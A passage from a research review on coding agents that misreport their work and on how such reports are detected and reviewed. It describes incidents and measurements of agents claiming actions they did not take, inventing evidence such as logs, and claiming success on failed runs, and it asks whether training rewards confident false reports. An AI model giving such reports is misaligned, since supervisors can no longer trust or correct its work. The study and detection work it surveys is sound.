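In the cases Yang and colleagues followed up, resolving a false report after the user challenged it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6 minutes). Some of that work was finishing the original task. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

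The worst cases sometimes become public complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 issues on the GitHub pages of coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 reports of harm during ordinary use. One incident can carry several labels:

| Label | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The agent claimed an action or investigation without evidence of having done it | 86 |
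| Fabrication | The agent also produced false evidence, such as an invented log | 53 |
| False assurance | The agent confidently presented flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 |

The labels describe what users could observe, and Al Hasan and Biswas state that they make no claim about a model's intent.

In September 2025, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. According to the developer, the agent then said it had reverted the file and that the diff showed no changes, but the changes were still there and visible in the diff.

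These counts show that agents sometimes invent actions and evidence, but not how often, because people seldom file an issue when an agent reports its work correctly. The number of sessions the 547 incidents came from is also unknown.

### What laboratories and benchmarks measure

The companies that build the models can test them under controlled conditions and read internal sessions that outsiders never see. Their tests differ widely. OpenAI's 2025 figures for Codex, for instance, cover only impossible tasks, which are probably rarer than fixes that work only in some conditions, and perhaps easier to judge.

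The definition of a false claim can also change the measured rate, even if the model's answers stay the same. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and included an "Impossible Coding Task". In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, it reports adopting a stricter definition of deception for that task after the official results came out.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 covers 886 sessions of ordinary work inside the company and identifies six recurring kinds of failure, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026). The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Both habits would produce the unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues found in public sessions. Transformer reports in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that OpenAI's examples of misconduct by GPT-5.6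 include made-up research results. These examples show that the behaviour persists in recent models, but we can't estimate a rate without knowing how the companies chose the sessions.

Failed runs are easier to count on benchmarks, because a program can check whether the agent completed the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claimed success in runs they had failed. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, they did so in 45–48% of failed runs in settings where only the agent could act, and in 3% in a telecoms setting where the customer could act too. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, they claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs that included an explicit statement about the outcome.

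These are shares of failures, so they can be high even for an agent that rarely gives a false report. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks and claims success in half of those failures falsely claims success in 5% of all tasks. The wide range also suggests that the setting matters a lot.

### What the reports leave out

A report with no false claims can still leave its reader badly informed. In the SWE-chat sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the final message mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary should leave out most file reads and searches, so the share of actions it mentions matters less than whether it includes the facts a supervisor needs.

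*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,799 questions about agents' work on 37 coding tasks, including their failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks. A language model answered each question twice, scoring 52.0% with the agent's reports and 92.7% with the full record. At the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the scores were 57.1% and 91.9%.

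Many of the questions concern details a supervisor doesn't need, but the gap was still about 36 points on those that two language models judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. In one case, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, noticed that if a user with a certain kind of custom account changed their password and then opened the site on another device, the server could crash instead of logging them out. The agent's progress reports didn't explain this condition.

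The reports often mentioned the right subject but left out details the reader needed. Two people classified a sample of the facts that the reader couldn't recover, and judged that 55% and 59% of the gap came from such missing details. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't say that the agent had written two test scripts with different purposes. A checker that only looks for whether a subject is mentioned would miss this problem.

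### An automatic checker

Yang and colleagues used their four categories to build FaithDetector, a checker that runs on the model GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the session record up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each with the record. For every claim, it returns a verdict, the relevant evidence and a reason. Its input doesn't include the user's later complaints.

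They compared it with a baseline in which the same model could search the same record but received only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Good claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Precision | 91% | 79% |
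| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for bad claims and one for good ones. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was higher than its F1 for bad claims alone, which was 88.9%.

One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, which the baseline missed. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent never looked at the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before the command, which normally creates it.

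The scores may overstate how well the checker works. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations could contain the same errors as the checker's output, and a false claim that nobody extracted from a report doesn't affect the scores. The comparison also can't show that the four categories caused the improvement, because FaithDetector's instructions were also more detailed in general.

The checker's precision would fall where false claims are rarer. If 2% of the claims in pull request descriptions were false and the checker performed as it did here, then among 10,000 claims it would catch 174 of the 200 false ones and wrongly flag about 220 of the others. More than half of the claims it flagged would not be false. It would also need a session record, which most pull requests lack.

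Other automatic judges have done much worse. Advani tested how often five language models ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, and the same judges reached only 0.54 on AppWorld. On tau2-bench, the judges tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success. FaithDetector may avoid this by checking one claim at a time against specific evidence, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

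### Does training reward false reports?

Tang and colleagues suggest that agents' training may favour work that looks finished over honest reports. A training system can score code automatically by running tests, but checking whether the agent described the work correctly is harder, so the score may not include it. If a language model also grades the answer and gives higher marks to confident endings, "Everything works" can score higher than "I couldn't check this part", regardless of which is true.

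Yang and colleagues cite a similar case in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's commands would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Training can also have the opposite effect. When OpenAI penalized Codex for results that didn't match its actions, it became much more likely to report that it had failed. Neither example shows that rewards caused the false reports in SWE-chat.

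OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 is compatible with the idea. Transformer reports that the company partly blames "overeagerness to complete the task" for the model's misconduct, though this explanation doesn't include what caused the overeagerness.

Some false reports may have a simpler cause. An agent can misread its own code, as in the database case, and then describe it wrongly but sincerely, if an agent can be sincere. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found another pattern that doesn't require a reward for exaggeration. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final message resembled the plan instead of the work (a correlation of 0.55). The agent may rely too heavily on the plan when it writes the summary. Their measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types and a typical report has only four claims.

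The training explanation remains untested. One direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with the usual rewards and the other with the same rewards plus a penalty for each false claim about its work. If the second copy made fewer false claims and completed as many tasks, the usual rewards would be at least part of the cause.

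## Are inaccurate descriptions caught before merging?

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, 28.3% of the pull requests flagged as serious mismatches were merged, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Most of this gap comes from Copilot, whose flagged pull requests were probably abandoned drafts, so the gap is weak evidence that reviewers notice false descriptions. Studies of rejected pull requests have found very few complaints about false descriptions, but many of the rejections they examined came with no explanation.

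### Merge rates

Gong and colleagues found that flagged pull requests still merged less often and more slowly (p < 0.001 for both) in regression models that controlled for the size of the change, the number of files, the type of task and the agent. The coefficients are only in the supplementary material, so the main text shows that an association remains but not how large it is.

Breaking the gap down by agent gives a better idea of where it comes from. The last two columns below are new calculations from Gong and colleagues' figures. The expected number is calculated as if an agent's flagged pull requests merged as often as its others.

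| Agent | Flagged | Merged | Expected merges | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 8 | 139 | 131 |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 80 | 112 | 32 |
| Cursor | 31 | 21 | 23 | 2 |
| Devin | 11 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 406 | 115 | 281 | 166 |

Copilot accounts for 79% of the shortfall. Without it, the merge rates are 62% for flagged pull requests and about 82% for the others, so the gap falls from 52 percentage points to about 20. Nearly all of the remaining shortfall comes from Codex. For the other three agents together, 27 of 44 flagged pull requests merged, compared with an expected 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

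Controlling for the agent doesn't remove the problem with Copilot, because most of the Copilot pull requests that were flagged probably had little or no code to merge, and they are still being compared with Copilot's other ones. A maintainer can close an empty draft without reading its description. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* counts 23 rejected fixes in which the agent or its provider had failed, a category that includes pull requests with no commits. In one case, Copilot had reached a request limit.

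The 32 missing Codex merges are harder to dismiss, and reviewers may have noticed misleading descriptions in some of these cases. But an agent that misunderstands a task can produce both a poor description and poor code, so the reviewer may have objected only to the code. If reviewers often questioned descriptions, we might expect more discussion on flagged pull requests. These received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, although abandoned drafts probably lowered that average.

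### Time to merge

Flagged pull requests took 55.8 hours on average to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the rest. Gong and colleagues conclude that a mismatch wastes about 40 hours per pull request, but the difference appears smaller in the averages they publish for each agent.

Those averages cover 112 of the 115 merged pull requests that the formula had flagged, and combining them gives a mean of about 34 hours. The averages for each type of task give the same result. To raise the mean to 55.8 hours, the three missing pull requests, all from Codex, would have to average about 850 hours, or five weeks. The averages for unflagged pull requests give a combined mean of about 13 hours, but they leave out 58 merges, which would have to average about 1,000 hours. The paper doesn't explain the omissions, but the breakdowns may have excluded unusually slow merges. These combined means and estimates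 are also new calculations, not the paper's.

The paper's effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.310, depends less on a few very slow merges. It means that a randomly chosen flagged merge would take longer than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 65% of the time.

The delay is also concentrated in Codex, whose flagged pull requests took 38.6 hours to merge, versus 5.7 for its others. For Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, the flagged ones merged faster on average, but there were only 14 of them. Who does the merging may explain the Codex result. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 81% of Codex's merged performance fixes were merged by the same developer who had started the agent. When developers merged their own agent's fixes, they usually did so within an hour. A pull request that needs a second person's approval may take much longer, however accurate its description is.

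The extra hours are also mostly waiting time. Leaving a pull request untouched over a weekend adds about 60 hours to its merge time without requiring anyone's attention.

### How many inaccurate descriptions get through

Of the 406 flagged pull requests, 115 merged, but at the formula's measured precision, about 105 of the 406 flags were false alarms. If the wrongly flagged pull requests merged at the same rate as the other flagged ones, about 85 of the 115 had real mismatches. It seems more likely that they merged at the ordinary rate of 80%, because their descriptions weren't seriously wrong, and in that case only about 30 of the 115 had real mismatches.

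The mismatches that the formula missed probably matter more than the ones it flagged. Rough estimates from the validation sample put the total number of clear mismatches between 550 and 1,064, and the formula flagged about 301 of them. If the missed ones merged at the ordinary rate, between 40% and 65% of all clear mismatches were merged. Nobody has checked that assumption, and the true share could be lower if pull requests with bad descriptions often have bad code too.

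These calculations can't count every error that reviewers catch. If a reviewer points out a false claim and somebody corrects the description, the finished pull request no longer contains a mismatch.

### What reviewers object to

Reviewers' comments and stated reasons for rejection provide more direct evidence. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and 109 from people. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejections from projects with at least 500 stars, excluding pull requests reviewed only by bots. Two studies already discussed also recorded why projects rejected agents' work.

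| Study | Rejections classified | No explanation found | Closest category to a false description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654 | 68% | None |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 41% had no meaningful human review | Wrong task description (7 cases) |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | None |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | 480 performance fixes | 61% | Doubt about the claimed benefit (6%) |

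None of the studies has a category for descriptions that claim something false. In the seven "wrong task description" cases, the agent instead misunderstood the task or gave too little context. In one of them, a maintainer wrote that they didn't know what the pull request was and that it didn't seem to belong in the project.

Reviewers may still sometimes object to false claims. Nakashima et al. and Ehsani et al. assigned each pull request one main reason, so one they classified as a failed test could also have drawn a complaint about its description. Unexplained rejections are also especially common for Copilot, the agent with the most flagged mismatches. Nakashima et al. found no explanation for 81% of its rejections.

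Ehsani and colleagues do quote one reviewer who, after several rounds of feedback, angrily told Devin that if it claimed to have "deleted 200 lines", it should act accordingly. The study classifies this as a failure to follow instructions. In the Skyrim add-on case, a reviewer's question led Copilot to admit that it had overstated a speed-up, but such questions were rare. In *Merged, Not Measured*, reviewers asked for a measurement on only 13 of the 480 rejected performance fixes.

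The same study found weak evidence that exaggerated descriptions are more common among rejected work. A Claude Opus model compared 40 pairs of performance fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. Without being told the outcomes, it rated 14 of the rejected descriptions and 7 of the merged ones as claiming too much. The sample is small, and the model was also given parts of the code, which may have influenced its ratings. The comparison also doesn't show that the maintainers noticed the exaggeration.

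Most merged pull requests show little sign of correction. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 of them and found that 79% had no revisions in response to feedback and no commits by a reviewer. This was true of 165 of the 167 Codex pull requests. When reviewers got involved, they mostly dealt with missing tests, CI settings and project conventions.

Reviewers say they want more than a good description. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. They said they were more willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond passing CI. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after merging. These are survey answers, and people with a long queue of pull requests may be less careful in practice.

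An experiment could test reviewers directly by adding false claims to otherwise accurate descriptions and counting how many the reviewers notice. No such experiment on agents' pull requests appears to exist.

### Comparing the description with the diff

The simplest checks require only the pull request. Gong and colleagues recommend looking for signs of an abandoned draft and checking whether the description seems too short for the amount of code. They don't report how well these checks work when reviewers use them.

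A program could also compare the file types a description mentions with those in the diff. Gong and colleagues used a formula that does this. It missed nearly half of the clear mismatches, but the researchers suggest running such checks before a pull request reaches reviewers, when the agent could still make the missing change or remove the claim.

Ogenrwot and Businge propose flagging pull requests whose descriptions are unusually dissimilar to their diffs. They didn't test this, and Gong and colleagues got poor results from the embedding model they tried, which is discouraging.

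Another option is to require the agent to cite a file for each claim. *VeeReview* has a similar rule for its own language model. If the model reports evidence in a pull request but cites a file that isn't there, the program marks the claim as unverified. The rule catches invented references, but not references to real test files that don't test the changed code.

### Tying claims to a version of the code

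A claim that is true of one commit can be false of the next, so some researchers propose storing each claim with its evidence and the version of the code it describes. *Assay* (2026) describes such a system, which rejects a claim if the evidence is missing or older than the latest edit, if the test command is fake, if the agent deleted a failing test, or if the agent approved the claim itself.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a related procedure, REVAL, which checks whether problems raised by reviewers are still fixed after later commits. It stores the tests for each problem, their results, and the text of every part of the program that those tests used. The results remain valid at a later version r only if none of those parts has changed:

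```
text of u in version r = stored text of u, for every part u the tests used
```

In the weather program, the evidence for the claim "Tries each download up to three times" might be a test that uses `fetch.py`. That evidence would still be valid after a commit that changes only the README, but the test would have to run again after a commit that changes the retry loop.

Alenezi tested REVAL on 441 invented review concerns in small Python programs. With tests based only on the reviewers' comments, REVAL reported a problem as fixed in 13% of the cases where the problem was still present. It also detected 88% of the cases in which a fixed problem came back. It always gave the same verdicts as rerunning the tests after every commit, with 34% fewer test runs. However, REVAL can't detect when a test misses part of the problem, and rerunning the test doesn't correct this. The study didn't test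 claims in descriptions or code from real projects.

Digitally signing stored evidence has a similar limit. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a valid signature identifies who produced a record and shows that it hasn't changed since, but doesn't show that the record is complete or that its claims are true.

Checkers that read the whole session can test more kinds of claims. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues tested on work reports, is the most accurate of those discussed here, but few pull requests include the session record it needs.

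### Attaching measurements

Sehgal and colleagues suggest that when agents make claims about speed, they attach the kind of activity record that BELOW collects. They advise against merging a performance change based on its description alone if the signal that the claimed mechanism should produce is missing or if the program's output has changed.

Their experiment shows this is practical for some changes. The build agent didn't always produce a usable test program, but it cost only about $0.37 per pull request. When the researchers compared the old code with itself, none of 1,796 checks showed a change, so false signals from random variation seem rare. They didn't test whether seeing these records helps reviewers make better decisions.

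A number alone is less useful, since many of the reported gains studied in *Merged, Not Measured* disappeared when the researchers ran the code. A repeatable performance test is better, but the reviewer still has to check what it requires. In one pull request to the scheduling program Cal.com, Devin reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test with a two-second limit. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, and the pull request was merged 1.1 hours after it was opened. Nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement. The test would fail if the calculation returned to its old speed, but it could still pass if most of the improvement were lost.
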